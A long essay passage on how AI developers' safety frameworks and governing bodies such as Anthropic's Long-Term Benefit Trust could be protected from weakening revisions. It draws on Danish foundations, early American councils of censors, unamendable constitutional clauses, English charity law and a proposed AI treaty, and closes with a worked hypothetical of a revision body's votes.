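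If that reading is correct, the main threat to the Trust now comes from inside Anthropic, because the people who can overrule the trustees work at the company whose policy the trustees are supposed to check. In 2023, critics worried mostly about investors who wanted faster returns. Public shareholders now have a minority of the general vote, and partners such as Google and Amazon hold shares that generally carry no vote, so Anthropic is probably better protected against public shareholders than it was against its venture investors.

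An employee who has given away a lot of stock has less to gain from a reckless launch, so tying votes to charitable pledges is a sensible precaution. But money is only one source of bias. People who have spent years building a model may sincerely think it is safe, or that a rival's would be worse. OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive against the board in 2023, and Anthropic's employees might similarly side with the founders in a dispute with the trustees.

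### The case for the Trust and the case against

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and declined to recommend it to others until it had seen how the structure worked. The designers tried to make the Trust hard to change but not permanent. Anthropic's strongest argument for the override is that a new institution rarely gets everything right the first time. If nobody could overrule five trustees who chose their own successors, the trustees might become rigid or foolish, and no one could then repair the arrangement.

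A body that can be overruled can still have power. An American president's veto matters even though Congress can overturn it, because two-thirds majorities are hard to assemble. But the comparison supports Anthropic's case only if the people who could overrule the Trust often disagree. Its seven founders, who left OpenAI together and have stayed united for more than five years, are unusually cohesive.

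Anthropic's founders designed the Trust for extreme cases, in which the safe choice would cost a great deal of money. The critics' best point is that people with money at stake have the most reason to use an override in those same cases. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University similarly told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Until then, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the board is cooperating with the Trust or the Trust has no power.

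OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman days before Thanksgiving 2023. According to TIME, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, spent the holiday weekend assuring investors and clients that nothing similar could happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic during the Trust's design, told TheWrap that stability was a key concern for the company, but that she could imagine a repeat there. Investors wanted to hear that the trustees could not suddenly overthrow the management. That assurance is a little worrying for anyone relying on the Trust for safety, because trustees without the power to cause a crisis at the company may also lack the power to stop the company.

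*What should I say publicly about accountability of frontier*, by a business ethics professor, calls the Trust "the best mechanism we have left", adds that this is faint praise, and raises the concern that founder control could in effect supersede it. thezvi objects more to the Trust's purpose, because he thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. If so, trustees with complete control of the board might still choose competent directors who have no particular opinion about capability thresholds.

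Anthropic responds to complaints about founder control by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The claim has some merit, because they chose the mission, gave the Trust its powers, and have made sacrifices for safety, including the delays to training and release in autumn 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". But thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that most of the slowdown Amodei has called for must happen across the whole industry or not at all. If the company ever falls short of the promise, the founders will be judging their own conduct, and the seventh director may decide whether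 anyone else can judge it too.

### Foundations that own companies

Denmark has had independent owners of large companies for much longer. Foundations control the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. Typically, a founder or the founder's family gave a controlling stake to a foundation, which has no owners and must follow the purpose in its charter.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and colleagues, found that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often than others, borrowed less and survived longer. Earlier studies had found them about as profitable as companies with ordinary investors. That result surprised many economists, who had expected managers to perform worse without owners seeking a personal profit.

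Henry Hansmann and Thomsen then compared Danish foundations with one another in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013). They found that companies tended to perform better when the foundation's governance was more separate from the company's management. This mildly supports keeping trustees apart from executives, and counts somewhat against giving a founder a say over the Trust's seventh director. But they measured economic performance, which is weak evidence of whether a company kept an expensive promise.

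Selection makes the findings on survival hard to interpret. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so the comparison excludes the weakest companies. A founder who gives away a fortune to keep a business intact may also have run it cautiously for decades. Researchers can compare companies of similar size in the same industry, but they can't easily measure a founder's temperament. Many ordinary companies also disappear because a competitor buys them. A controlling foundation can block such a sale, so part of the difference in survival may come from its votes rather than from better management.

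A company can also survive for a century but lose its purpose. Most Danish foundations want their company to prosper and to pay for research or charity, so profit usually serves their purpose. Anthropic's trustees may have to defend a rule that makes the company poorer, and the Danish record has few examples of foundations doing that.

Danish foundations also tend to have firmer control than the Trust. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chairman and six other directors agreed to leave after a dispute with its controlling foundation about how to renew the board. The disagreement was about running the business, but it shows that directors may give way to an owner with enough votes to replace them. Danish foundations also usually receive dividends, so they can pay for their own staff and advice, whereas Anthropic's trustees have to ask the company for resources. OpenAI's nonprofit is closer to the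 Danish model in both control and funding, because it has a large shareholding and can appoint the whole board.

Danish law adds a protection that Anthropic's arrangement lacks. A foundation needs permission from a public authority to change its purpose, so its board and the company's managers cannot do so on their own.

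## How have constitutions been revised and guarded?

A public authority can refuse to let a Danish foundation change its purpose. A state has no authority above it, so drafters have had to build the check into the constitution itself. They have tried councils that meet every few years, permanent commissions, clauses that nobody may amend, and courts that can strike down amendments. The Council of Censors, which Pennsylvania created in 1776, is one of the oldest of these devices and the closest match for a revision body.

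### Pennsylvania's Council of Censors

Pennsylvania's legislature could not amend the 1776 constitution or propose amendments. Only the Council of Censors could start the process (CSAC, *Introduction to Ratification in Pennsylvania*, 2023). Voters were to elect a council in October 1783 and every seven years after that, choosing two members for the city of Philadelphia and two for each county. Each council's powers would last one year.

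Lewis Meader's *The Council of Censors* (1899) reprints section 47 of the constitution, which gave the censors two jobs. The first was to find out whether the constitution had been "preserved inviolate in every part", including whether the legislature or the executive had taken more power than it allowed them. For this they could summon witnesses and papers, censure officials publicly, order impeachments and recommend the repeal of laws. The second was to call a convention to amend the constitution if two-thirds of all the elected censors agreed that there was an "absolute necessity" for it. They then had to publish the proposed amendments at least six months before voters chose the convention. Combining the two jobs made some sense, since people who have just studied where the rules failed should know which ones need changing.

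Two parties had fought over the constitution from the start. The Constitutionalists supported it, while the Republicans (no relation to the modern party) wanted to replace it and had called the council a "jubilee of tyranny". In October 1783 the Republicans won a majority on the council, but not two-thirds.

In the minutes of the Council of Censors for January 1784, the Republican majority complained that a faction controlling the single legislative chamber could pass tyrannical laws unchecked. They proposed a second chamber, a governor in place of the executive council, secure tenure for judges, and the abolition of the Council of Censors itself. The proposals passed by 12 votes to 9, but calling a convention to amend the constitution required the support of 18 of the 26 elected censors. The Republicans therefore appealed to the public and adjourned until June.

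That month a Republican censor resigned, and Philadelphia elected George Bryan, a leading Constitutionalist, in his place. Other seats and attendance also shifted, giving the Constitutionalists a majority. In September the council resolved, 14 to 8, that there was no absolute necessity for a convention. CSAC attributes the reversal to "fortuitous events", but Meader mentions a petition from 18,000 citizens against any change and takes Bryan's victory as a sign of public opinion.

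The two-thirds rule stopped a party with a small majority from rewriting the constitution, as was presumably intended. It also left faults in place, and even the Constitutionalists admitted in their closing address that the constitution doubtless had some. Joseph Reed, a former head of the state's executive, thought the Republicans might have got their convention if they had asked for fewer changes.

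### Madison's verdict

In *The Federalist 50* (1788), James Madison used Pennsylvania's Council of Censors as evidence that periodic reviews could not keep a government within its limits. Several censors were judging their own work, since two had been vice-presidents of the state and fourteen had sat in its assembly. They split into two fixed parties, and the same men opposed each other on every question, even minor ones. Madison took this as proof that passion was driving their decisions, because people who reason coolly about many separate matters will sometimes disagree with their friends. He had also never heard of the government changing a practice because the council objected.

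He thought barring former officials would not have helped, because the seats would have gone to less able people backed by the same parties. He also saw a problem with any fixed interval. If reviews come often, the censors judge recent measures while people are still angry about them. If reviews are far apart, the prospect of censure in ten or twenty years will hardly restrain a legislature that badly wants something now, and by then the abuse may be too well established to undo.

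Madison wasn't neutral, because he was defending a federal constitution built on the rival idea that the branches of government should check one another. He also conceded that a single trial in such a divided state might not be conclusive. But Meader's account supports Madison's charge of partisanship, since Meader found only one occasion on which a censor broke with his party. Madison's criticism is weaker as a case against revision bodies, because he said he was considering the council as a way to enforce the constitution, not to amend it.

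New York avoided the problem of late review by examining laws before they took effect. The historian Angus Harwood Brown describes the state's Council of Revision in *The Constitution before the Court*. The governor and senior judges sat on the council and could veto bills, though two-thirds of both houses could override them. The council issued 128 vetoes between 1777 and 1821.

Pennsylvania never elected a second Council of Censors. In September 1789, a year before the next election was due, the legislature voted 39 to 17 to call a convention itself. It argued that the council was too slow and too expensive, and that it gave small counties as much weight as large ones. Opponents replied that the legislature had no right to do this and that it amounted to a kind of revolution. They were right about the text of the constitution, but nobody could make the legislature obey it. The new constitution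 of 1790 left out the council and included most of what the Republicans had wanted in 1784.

### Vermont's longer trial

Vermont copied the council in 1777 but made changes that avoided some of the faults Madison later criticized. Voters statewide elected its thirteen censors, and serving members of the government could not stand. According to *The Amendment Process*, an account by the state archives (VSARA), Vermont became the first state to amend its constitution by a procedure set out in the constitution itself, in 1786.

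That first revision gives some reason to doubt that such a body will guard the founders' purpose. The Vermont Secretary of State reports that people generally saw the 1786 constitution, which came out of the censors' proposals, as a retreat from the founders' more radical republicanism.

Later councils mostly proposed changes that conventions then refused. In 1814 a convention rejected 23 amendments with no votes in favour. The censors first proposed a senate in 1792, and a convention accepted one only in 1836, at the fifth attempt, by 116 votes to 113. The two bodies disagreed partly because they had different electorates. Each town, however small, sent one delegate to a convention, while the councils kept proposing to base representation on population. The town delegates were protecting both the founders' arrangement and their own towns' power, and it is impossible to tell from their votes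 which mattered more to them.

In 1856 the censors tried to bypass the towns. The constitution did not specify how to choose a convention, so they called one with 90 delegates apportioned by population. The delegates met, declared that the censors had acted unwisely, and adjourned without considering the amendments.

The censors had little more success at guarding the constitution. In 1799 they ordered the legislature to impeach a county sheriff for overcharging for summoning jurors. A legislative committee recalculated his fees and found that he had been entitled to slightly more than he charged, and the legislature dismissed the order. One censor, arguing in 1869 for abolishing the council, recalled that an earlier council had censured laws from the War of 1812. "It undid nothing, it righted nothing," he said, adding that the voters had already dealt with the legislators responsible.

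Supporters of the council replied that legislators who could propose amendments would always be tinkering with the constitution. They lost in 1870, when a convention voted 123 to 85 to abolish the council and let the legislature propose amendments, but only once every ten years. VSARA attributes the campaign for abolition largely to the Republican Party, which was strongest in the towns that the censors threatened.

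The ten-year lock kept Vermont from promptly correcting its constitution. In 1965 federal courts ordered the state to give its citizens equal representation, and the legislature complied. But the state constitution still required one representative per town, and nobody could propose changing it until 1970. The Vermont House therefore technically breached the state constitution until voters approved an amendment in 1974. On the same day, they shortened the lock to four years.

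### Permanent commissions

Utah has tried a permanent commission with less power than the censors had. Its legislature created a Constitutional Revision Commission in 1969. According to the Utah State Archives' *Constitutional Revision Commission Reports*, the commission's reports assess the constitution part by part and recommend changes. The commission cannot call a convention or put an amendment to the voters.

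The Utah Legislature's *Constitutional Revision Commission Amendments* (1999) required legislators, for a time, to obtain the commission's recommendations before acting. Under the 2010 edition of the Utah Code's *Constitutional Revision Commission Act*, the commission still had to examine the whole constitution. Legislative leaders of either party and the sponsor of any proposed amendment could also ask for its advice.

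By the following year, the legislature had removed most of this from the Utah Code. The commission now gave advice only at the request of the governor, a legislative management committee or the whole legislature by joint resolution. Minority leaders could no longer request advice on their own, and the section on the commission's duties no longer required the legislature to wait for the commission's views. The commission remained in the code until at least 2017. Utah's legislators could narrow their own adviser's role by passing an ordinary law, though they may only have wanted to save money or time.

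Florida has protected its commission better by putting it in the state constitution. Every twenty years, the commission's 37 members, most of them chosen by the governor and legislative leaders, can send amendments straight to the voters. Voters rejected all eight of its first proposals in 1978 and accepted all seven that reached the ballot in 2018. Critics of the 2018 commission complained that it had bundled unrelated subjects. In one case, people who wanted to ban offshore oil drilling also had to vote for a ban on vaping in indoor workplaces. A body that decides how proposals are worded and grouped has considerable influence over the result, even when the public makes the final decision.

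### Amendments that courts refuse

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, forbids some amendments whatever the majority, because a previous constitution had fallen partly by legal means. In March 1933 the German parliament let Hitler's government make laws that departed from that constitution. It did so by the two-thirds majority that amendments required, after the government had arrested or driven off many of its opponents. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law bars amendments that would remove the federal system, the states' part in making laws, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy.

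In 1970, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered whether Article 79(3) barred an amendment that allowed secret surveillance without ordinary judicial review. Five judges upheld the amendment and three thought it violated the clause. The court does not appear to have struck down any amendment under the clause since then. Legislators may be respecting the limit, or the judges may be reading it so narrowly that it rarely matters.

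India's constitution has no such clause, so its Supreme Court set its own limit on amendments. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), the judges ruled by seven to six that parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not alter its "basic structure". They did not agree on a list of what that structure contained. Two years later, the court used the doctrine against an amendment that barred judges from reviewing the prime minister's disputed election. In 1980 it struck down another, in which parliament had declared its own amending power unlimited. In both cases the court did what a guardian should, but in 1976 it had accepted that the government could detain people during an emergency without letting them challenge their detention in court.

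Yaniv Roznai, an Israeli legal scholar, explains the theory behind such limits in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017). He argues that the people hold the original power to make a constitution, and that when they make one, they delegate a smaller power to amend it to a legislature or some other body. That body cannot use its delegated power to destroy the constitution that granted it. An amendment that removes the principles that give a constitution its identity amounts to a new constitution, which only the people can adopt. On this view, the limit exists even if the constitution doesn't mention it. Roznai also argues that courts should interfere less as the amending procedure comes closer to a considered decision by the people themselves.

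The distinction is persuasive, but it assumes that the people made the original constitution, which is often true only in theory. Voters did not ratify Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 or Vermont's of 1777, and West Germany adopted the Basic Law without a referendum. A later amendment may have more popular support than the principle it violates. It is also unclear when many small amendments add up to a replacement, and a court that reviews them one at a time could approve them all.

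### Who should guard a constitution?

Carl Schmitt, a jurist in Germany's Weimar Republic, argued in *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931) that courts should not guard the constitution. A judge, he reasoned, applies a settled rule to a set of facts. But when people seriously disagree about what a constitution means, there is no settled rule, and whoever resolves the disagreement is making constitutional law. Schmitt thought this was a political decision that somebody with political authority should make. He chose the president, whom the whole people elected and who, he hoped, could stand above the parties in parliament.

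Hans Kelsen, who had helped draft Austria's constitution and had sat on its constitutional court, replied the same year. He accepted that constitutional judges make political choices, but said that all judges do so to some degree. He argued that giving the role to the president instead would not remove the politics. A constitution exists to restrain people with power, and the German president had a great deal of it, so he would be judging his own conduct. Kelsen preferred an independent court that could annul a law but not write one. In an earlier lecture, he had also warned against asking such a court to enforce words like "justice" or "freedom", because the judges would have to decide for themselves what these meant.

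Kelsen had the better argument about whether officials should judge their own acts, and events soon supported him. Germany's president appointed Hitler as chancellor in January 1933 and signed a decree suspending basic liberties the next month. But in the same year, Austria's government disabled the constitutional court on which Kelsen had served, so an independent guardian was not enough either.

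Americans had raised Schmitt's worry about judges much earlier. In 1787 Richard Dobbs Spaight, a delegate to the convention that wrote the federal constitution, complained that a court with power over legislation would leave his state "subject to the will of three individuals". James Iredell, a future Supreme Court justice, answered that a legislature gets all its power from the constitution, so judges must disregard a law that contradicts it. Iredell's view eventually prevailed, but Brown finds that most of the founding generation shared Spaight's. Madison also feared that judges would be too weak, and pointed out that Rhode Island's legislature had replaced judges who refused to carry out an unconstitutional law.

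Some constitutional guardians were political bodies rather than courts. Historians usually treat the "Constitutional Jury" that Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès proposed for France in 1795 as an ancestor of the modern constitutional court. Legal History Blog's *Brown on Sieyès's Constitutional Jury and the Pennsylvania Council of Censors* (2024) summarises an article in which Brown instead places the jury in a tradition of political guardians that includes Pennsylvania's censors. But a political guardian can substitute its own aims for the founders' as easily as a court can, as Vermont's first censors arguably did.

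The danger is greatest when the guardian's own position is at stake. In 2015 India's Supreme Court used the basic structure doctrine to strike down an amendment that would have reduced senior judges' control over judicial appointments. The judges said they were protecting judicial independence, which could reasonably be called a basic principle. But they were also protecting their own power, and no higher body could review whether they had confused the two.

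### How long constitutions last

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by the political scientists and lawyers Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, is the best-known statistical study of these questions. They collected the constitutions of independent states from 1789 to 2005. Using methods similar to those medical researchers use to study patients' survival, they estimated how a constitution's design, and events such as a change of regime, affected the risk that a country would replace or suspend it in a given year.

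*The Endurance of National Constitutions* estimates that half of all constitutions would last no longer than 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if more groups had a part in making and upholding them, if they covered matters in more detail, and if they were easier to amend. The book treats a constitution as a bargain that the parties will want to renegotiate when circumstances change. If amendment is too hard, they may abandon the whole text, roughly as Pennsylvania's legislature did in 1789.

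Ease of amendment is hard to measure. Counting amendments isn't enough, since a country may amend its constitution often because the procedure is easy or because the constitution badly needs changing. Elkins and his colleagues instead estimated how often a country would be likely to amend under a given procedure, after allowing for other influences. Ginsburg and Melton later questioned how much the procedure matters, finding in a 2015 article that a country's amendment habits under its previous constitution predicted the rate of amendment better than the formal rules did. The United States also fits the pattern badly. Its constitution is very hard to amend but has lasted since 1789, partly because judges have updated its meaning without changing the words.

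The study measures only whether constitutions survive, which is the larger problem for a body meant to guard a text's purpose. A constitution that has been amended beyond recognition counts as surviving, and so does one that the government ignores. Flexible constitutions may last longer partly because they allow the changes that a guardian would want to prevent. The findings are decent evidence that excessive rigidity makes people more likely to discard a constitution, but much weaker evidence that an easily amended one keeps its founders' aims.

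### Where the comparison fails

A company has no electorate. Pennsylvania's censors could take their disputes to the voters, and Florida's commission must put its proposals to them. A company's shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and most people whom a dangerous model could harm own none. Roznai's argument is also weaker when applied to a safety framework, because no public body delegated the power to amend the framework. The executives who wrote the first version had no more authority from the public than those who later revise it.

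People can also leave a company far more easily than they can leave a state. The losing party in Pennsylvania stayed and won a later election. In 2023, OpenAI's staff were ready to leave within days, and engineers and investors who dislike a strict rule can move to a competitor with a looser one. A state still governs its territory if it keeps an unpopular clause, but an AI developer that keeps an unpopular rule may lose so many people that the rule protects very little. The threat to leave can also help safety, since a developer that weakens its rules risks losing the researchers who joined because of them.

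Finally, constitutions mostly deal with things that change slowly. Human dignity means much the same from one decade to the next, while a test of whether a model can help a novice make a weapon may be out of date within months. Anthropic adopted nine versions of its framework in less than three years, which is shorter than the interval between elections of Pennsylvania's Council of Censors. Madison thought a review could come too soon for calm judgment or too late to prevent harm. A review at an AI developer could easily have both problems, because the model may already be in use while the people who made the decision are still defending it.

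## Which changes should the body be unable to make?

Anthropic uses the same procedure to correct a typing error in its safety framework and to redefine a danger. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on European rules, also has a single procedure. Every update needs approval from a board-level committee (or another independent body) that oversees risk, and from auditors who are independent of management. A single procedure will probably be too slow for some changes, such as replacing a faulty test, or too easy for others, such as dropping a promise.

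A framework could instead make changes harder to adopt the closer they come to its purpose. The table illustrates one way to do this with a hypothetical seven-member revision body. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has rules like these.

| Layer | Votes needed | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of measurement | 4 of 7 | Staff run the old and new tests side by side |
| Thresholds and safeguards | 5 of 7 | The body publishes its reasons before the change takes effect |
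| Commitments | 5 of 7 | Someone outside the company consents |
| Purpose | The body cannot change it | Any change goes through the company's charter |

Four of the seven votes should be enough to change a method, because methods change often and staff can usually reverse a mistake. Requiring five votes to loosen a threshold means that a faction of four must persuade one of the other three members. Commitments are promises to people outside the company, which is a good reason to ask an outsider before withdrawing one. The body must be unable to change the purpose, because it could otherwise approve any change by first rewriting the standard that change had to meet.

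A five-vote rule also makes thresholds harder to tighten, so it might be better to require only four votes for a stricter rule. Members would then argue about which changes were stricter. For example, Anthropic's clarification of what counts as a "doubling" of AI progress could be read as stricter or looser. It is safest to require five votes whenever members disagree about whether a change is stricter.

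A new pass mark on a test can undo a promise, so the procedure for a change should depend on what the change does, wherever it appears in the text. The rules could let any two members move a proposal up to the next stricter procedure. They might abuse this to delay changes they disliked, but a new test would be delayed only until a fifth member agreed.

### How charities change their purposes

English charity law has long separated means from ends, because charities often outlive the conditions their founders had in mind. A court or the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, can amend a charity's constitution through a document called a scheme. Radcliffe Chambers' *Problematic Purposes and Tricky Trustees* (2023) quotes the Court of Appeal's distinction between administrative schemes, which change how a charity is run, and cy-près schemes (from the French for "as near as possible"),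 which change its purposes. Trustees can make many administrative changes themselves. When they lack the power, they can turn to the court or the Commission, either of which can make an administrative scheme for any type of charity (Mills, *Administrative schemes for charities*, 2026).

Purposes are harder to change. Part 6 of the Charities Act 2011, *Cy-près powers and assistance and supervision of charities by court and Commission* (2022), lists the circumstances that allow it. A purpose may be changed if the charity has achieved it or can't carry it out, if others already provide for it adequately, or if it has become useless or harmful. The broadest ground is that the purpose is no longer a "suitable and effective" way of using the money, given the spirit of the gift and present social and economic conditions. When the court or the Commission chooses a new purpose, it must consider the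 spirit of the original gift, how close the new purpose is to the old one, and whether it will work today.

In the 1920s a donor set up a fund that was to grow until it could help pay off Britain's entire national debt, but the debt grew far faster than the fund. The trustee wanted to turn the fund into a grant-making charity. In 2022 the High Court instead ordered that the money go towards reducing the debt, which was close to what the donor wanted but made almost no difference to the debt. A test that requires changes to stay close to the founder's aim can therefore preserve that aim in a form that achieves very little.

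People also disagree about which parts of a founder's text are ends rather than means. In Counsel's *Baddeley v Sparrow and others*, a tribunal had amended a scheme for a recreation ground because it held that one purpose of the trust was to keep the ground as open space. A higher tribunal found that preserving that particular piece of land was not a purpose of the trust. The same disagreement could arise over an AI developer's promise to pause development. Some people there would see the pause as part of what the founders wanted, and others as a way to achieve it.

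The most useful idea here for a safety framework is probably that someone has to show failure before making a major change. A company that wanted to drop a commitment would have to show that it had fulfilled the commitment, could not carry it out, or could no longer achieve anything by it, and then propose the closest workable replacement. The Act has a suitable procedure, though only for certain money raised by appeals. Trustees can choose a new purpose for that money by majority vote, but if it exceeds £1,000 they must send the Commission their reasons and wait for its written consent.

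### A treaty with adjustable definitions

The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a similar division. It would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, partly by limiting the computation used to train a model. Under Article XIV, the revision clause, technical staff can change definitions and methods if a majority of a 15-member council of states agrees. Changing the purpose of an article or the voting procedures requires an amendment, which any member state can block.

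The limits on training computation should be easy to revise because computation is only a stand-in for danger. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training. They propose a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Models trained with that much computation will become more capable as algorithms improve, so the ceiling may have to fall. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), calls its thresholds "imperfect proxies" and would have states review the main one at least once a year.

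A change to a definition can be easy to make and still defeat the original purpose. If the council raised the ceiling a thousandfold, the treaty would still ban superintelligence, but developers could do much of what the ban was meant to prevent. A developer's revision body could similarly undermine a rule by redefining a word like "novice".

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose deals with this by giving each council member a veto over technical changes. They argue that the need for consensus makes the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax the limits. But the council would at first contain only the United States and China, so the veto would stop either government from acting alone but wouldn't protect the limits if both had the same reason to relax them. The two could also amend the purpose between themselves, while other countries could only make recommendations.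 The purpose is therefore much less secure than in the book's version, where every state has to accept an amendment.

### Three tests for a change

A framework could require a proposal to pass certain tests as well as a vote. The most obvious test is that a change must leave protection at least as strong as before. Anthropic already promises this for one set of safeguards. Part of that promise has a fixed baseline, because the filters that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons must be at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic used, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers.

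Protection is very hard to measure, though. A filter's failure rate depends on who is attacking it, and attackers learn. Developers also can't wait for a catastrophe to find out which of two safeguards was better. And if a company keeps the same filter while its model becomes more capable, each harmful answer the filter fails to block could do more damage. The test should therefore compare the remaining danger, which is even harder to measure than the filter's strength. The best available rule may be that whoever proposes a change must justify it, and that the old safeguard stays if the evidence is unclear.

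Another test is whether the new text covers the same harms as the old one. This is easier to check because a reader can compare the two lists. Under this test, OpenAI would have had to explain exactly which rules would cover persuasion after removing it from the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic would have had to explain why it removed references to cyber operations. But a company can keep a harm on the list and set its threshold so high that no model reaches it. The test also favours harms that people identified early over those they identified later.

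The remaining test would forbid the body to relax a rule because a model is about to breach it. Motives are hard to establish, so a rule about timing would work better. A relaxed rule could apply only to models whose training began after the body published it. Under that restriction, Anthropic would have had to judge Claude Opus 4 by the earlier wording about insiders, which it changed eight days before the release. But a developer that expected trouble with next year's model could still propose the change this year, before there were any test results. The timing rule would also delay some justified corrections.

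None of these tests directly checks whether a change serves the purpose. That is worth checking, but the answer depends on how the founders wrote the purpose. Almost any change could be consistent with ensuring that a model's benefits exceed its costs for the world. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is more useful, because members can ask whether a proposal makes such harm more likely. Founders could also list, at the start, a few changes they would regard as a betrayal. The list would be incomplete, but a later member could hardly claim that the founders would have welcomed a change on it.

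### A hypothetical case

In this invented example, a company's framework has a threshold for models that give people with only basic scientific training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A model that crosses the threshold must have a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. Staff treat a score of 60% on a set of laboratory problems as a warning that a model may have crossed the threshold. A new model scores 57% halfway through its training, and staff expect it to pass 60% within a month. Managers bring three proposals to the seven-member revision body.

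Some of the laboratory problems have leaked onto the internet, so the model may have memorised the answers. Staff want to replace them with an exercise in which volunteers plan harmless laboratory work, with and without the model's help. The model would trigger the warning if it raised the volunteers' success rate by 30 percentage points.

The body asks staff to try the exercise on two older models that the company had treated as over the threshold. One raises the success rate by 35 points and the other by 22. With a pass mark of 30, the second model would no longer count as dangerous, so the proposal would raise the threshold as well as improve the test, and would need five votes. The body instead adopts the exercise with a pass mark of 20, by four votes to three. It also keeps the old test for the current model and treats a warning from either test as enough. This could well cause a false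 alarm, since the second older model may have scored well only because of the leak, but a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary filter.

Managers propose raising the threshold so that it applies only when a model helps with every stage of making a weapon. They argue that help with one stage is of little use to someone who can't manage the others. The argument may have some merit, and a biologist on the body agrees with it, but the current model is three points from the warning score. Five members vote for the change and publish their reasons. Under the timing rule, the change applies only to models whose training starts later, so the current model stays under the old threshold. If managers had withdrawn the proposal on learning this, that would have suggested they wanted the change for the current model.

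**A weaker safeguard and a promise.** The filter slows the model down, and customers complain. Managers want to replace it with an overnight check of conversations, ban anyone who asks for help with weapons, and introduce a faster filter in six months. In a trial, testers send 1,000 requests for such help. The filter lets 4 through. Without it, the model answers 90, and the overnight check identifies 85 of the senders. The overnight check also catches far more fraud than the filter did, so managers say users and the public will be better protected overall.

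Catching more fraud doesn't make up for giving more people help with weapons, even if the managers are right about the total amount of misuse. Banning someone doesn't take back an answer they have already read, and the promised filter would protect nobody for six months. The body refuses, but says the managers can remove the old filter once the new one has done at least as well.

Even that condition is harder to apply than it looks. A filter that lets through 4 of 1,000 requests in a trial could easily have a true failure rate between about 1 and 10 in 1,000. Testers would need roughly 20,000 attempts on each filter to have a good chance of distinguishing a rate of 4 in 1,000 from 6 in 1,000, and real attackers would not behave like a random sample of testers.

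The example also assumes that members apply the tests honestly. Five members who badly wanted the third proposal could declare that protection was equal. To guard against this, someone else could decide whether a proposal passes the tests, leaving the body to decide whether it is a good idea. At the least, members should have to write down the evidence they relied on, so that a later reader could find the mistake.

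### Urgent changes and expiry dates

Some dangers require action before a council can meet. In the treaty published with the book, *Article III* lets the head of the technical staff change the computation limits immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This is sensible, but the wording doesn't require emergency changes to be stricter. The head could also raise a limit on the ground that inaction would pose a security risk, perhaps because a country outside the treaty was getting ahead.

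A developer can do more than its framework requires without amending it. Anthropic said in version 3.1 of its policy that it remained free to pause development even if the policy didn't call for it. An emergency power to tighten the rules matters more when managers don't want to go beyond what the framework requires. A framework could let the company's senior safety officer, or any three members of the revision body, impose a stricter rule for 30 days while the others decide whether to keep it.

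Urgent loosening should be much rarer, but it should not be banned completely. During an outbreak, a filter might block doctors who need information about a pathogen. A security rule might lock out the engineers trying to repair a breach. The body could allow a 30-day exception with five votes and require the ordinary procedure for anything longer. Otherwise, members could keep renewing the exception and in effect create a new rule without debating it.

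Expiry dates suit exceptions because the stricter rule returns if nobody acts. They are dangerous for safeguards because a company could end a protection by failing to hold a meeting. A safeguard should instead have a review date and stay in force until the body changes it. METR's template requires a review of the whole framework at least every twelve months, and sooner after a serious incident or near miss or when the risks change materially. It also requires the developer to define at least one level of danger beyond what its models have reached, and the protections that level would need. A body that enforced those two rules might have made OpenAI finish its section on Critical models before it had such a model.

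### Small changes that add up

Suppose a framework allowed any change that reduced protection by no more than 5%, because so small a difference was considered immaterial. Eight such changes could reduce protection to about 66% of the original (0.95<sup>8</sup>). Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, though several of those revisions made it stricter. Nobody can measure protection this precisely, but the example shows why it isn't enough to compare each version only with the one before it.

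The Charities Act has a fault that could let a charity end up far from its first purposes. Once a scheme has altered a charity's purposes, the Act treats the altered ones as the "original purposes" for the next change, so each new purpose has to be close only to the last. The duty to consider the spirit of the original gift may limit this, because the Act does not redefine that phrase.

It would be safer to compare each proposal with a fixed baseline as well. Anthropic's policy already has a few fixed points besides its first filters. For example, its threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. Anthropic's public archive of former Roadmap goals also makes comparisons over long periods easier. But the section on policy changes in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers only those made since the previous report.

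A fixed baseline becomes outdated. In a few years the first filters may be so easy to bypass that matching them would offer little protection. The body could raise the baseline with four votes as better protections became normal. Lowering it should need the same outside consent as dropping a commitment, because a lower baseline would permit later changes that the old one would have stopped.

### Would these rules bring back the rigidity?

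One could object that fixed rules caused much of the trouble. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals, according to thezvi. Anthropic also says it can't specify in much detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be needed. If that is right, rules that take five votes and an outsider's consent to change could leave a company stuck with bad guesses.

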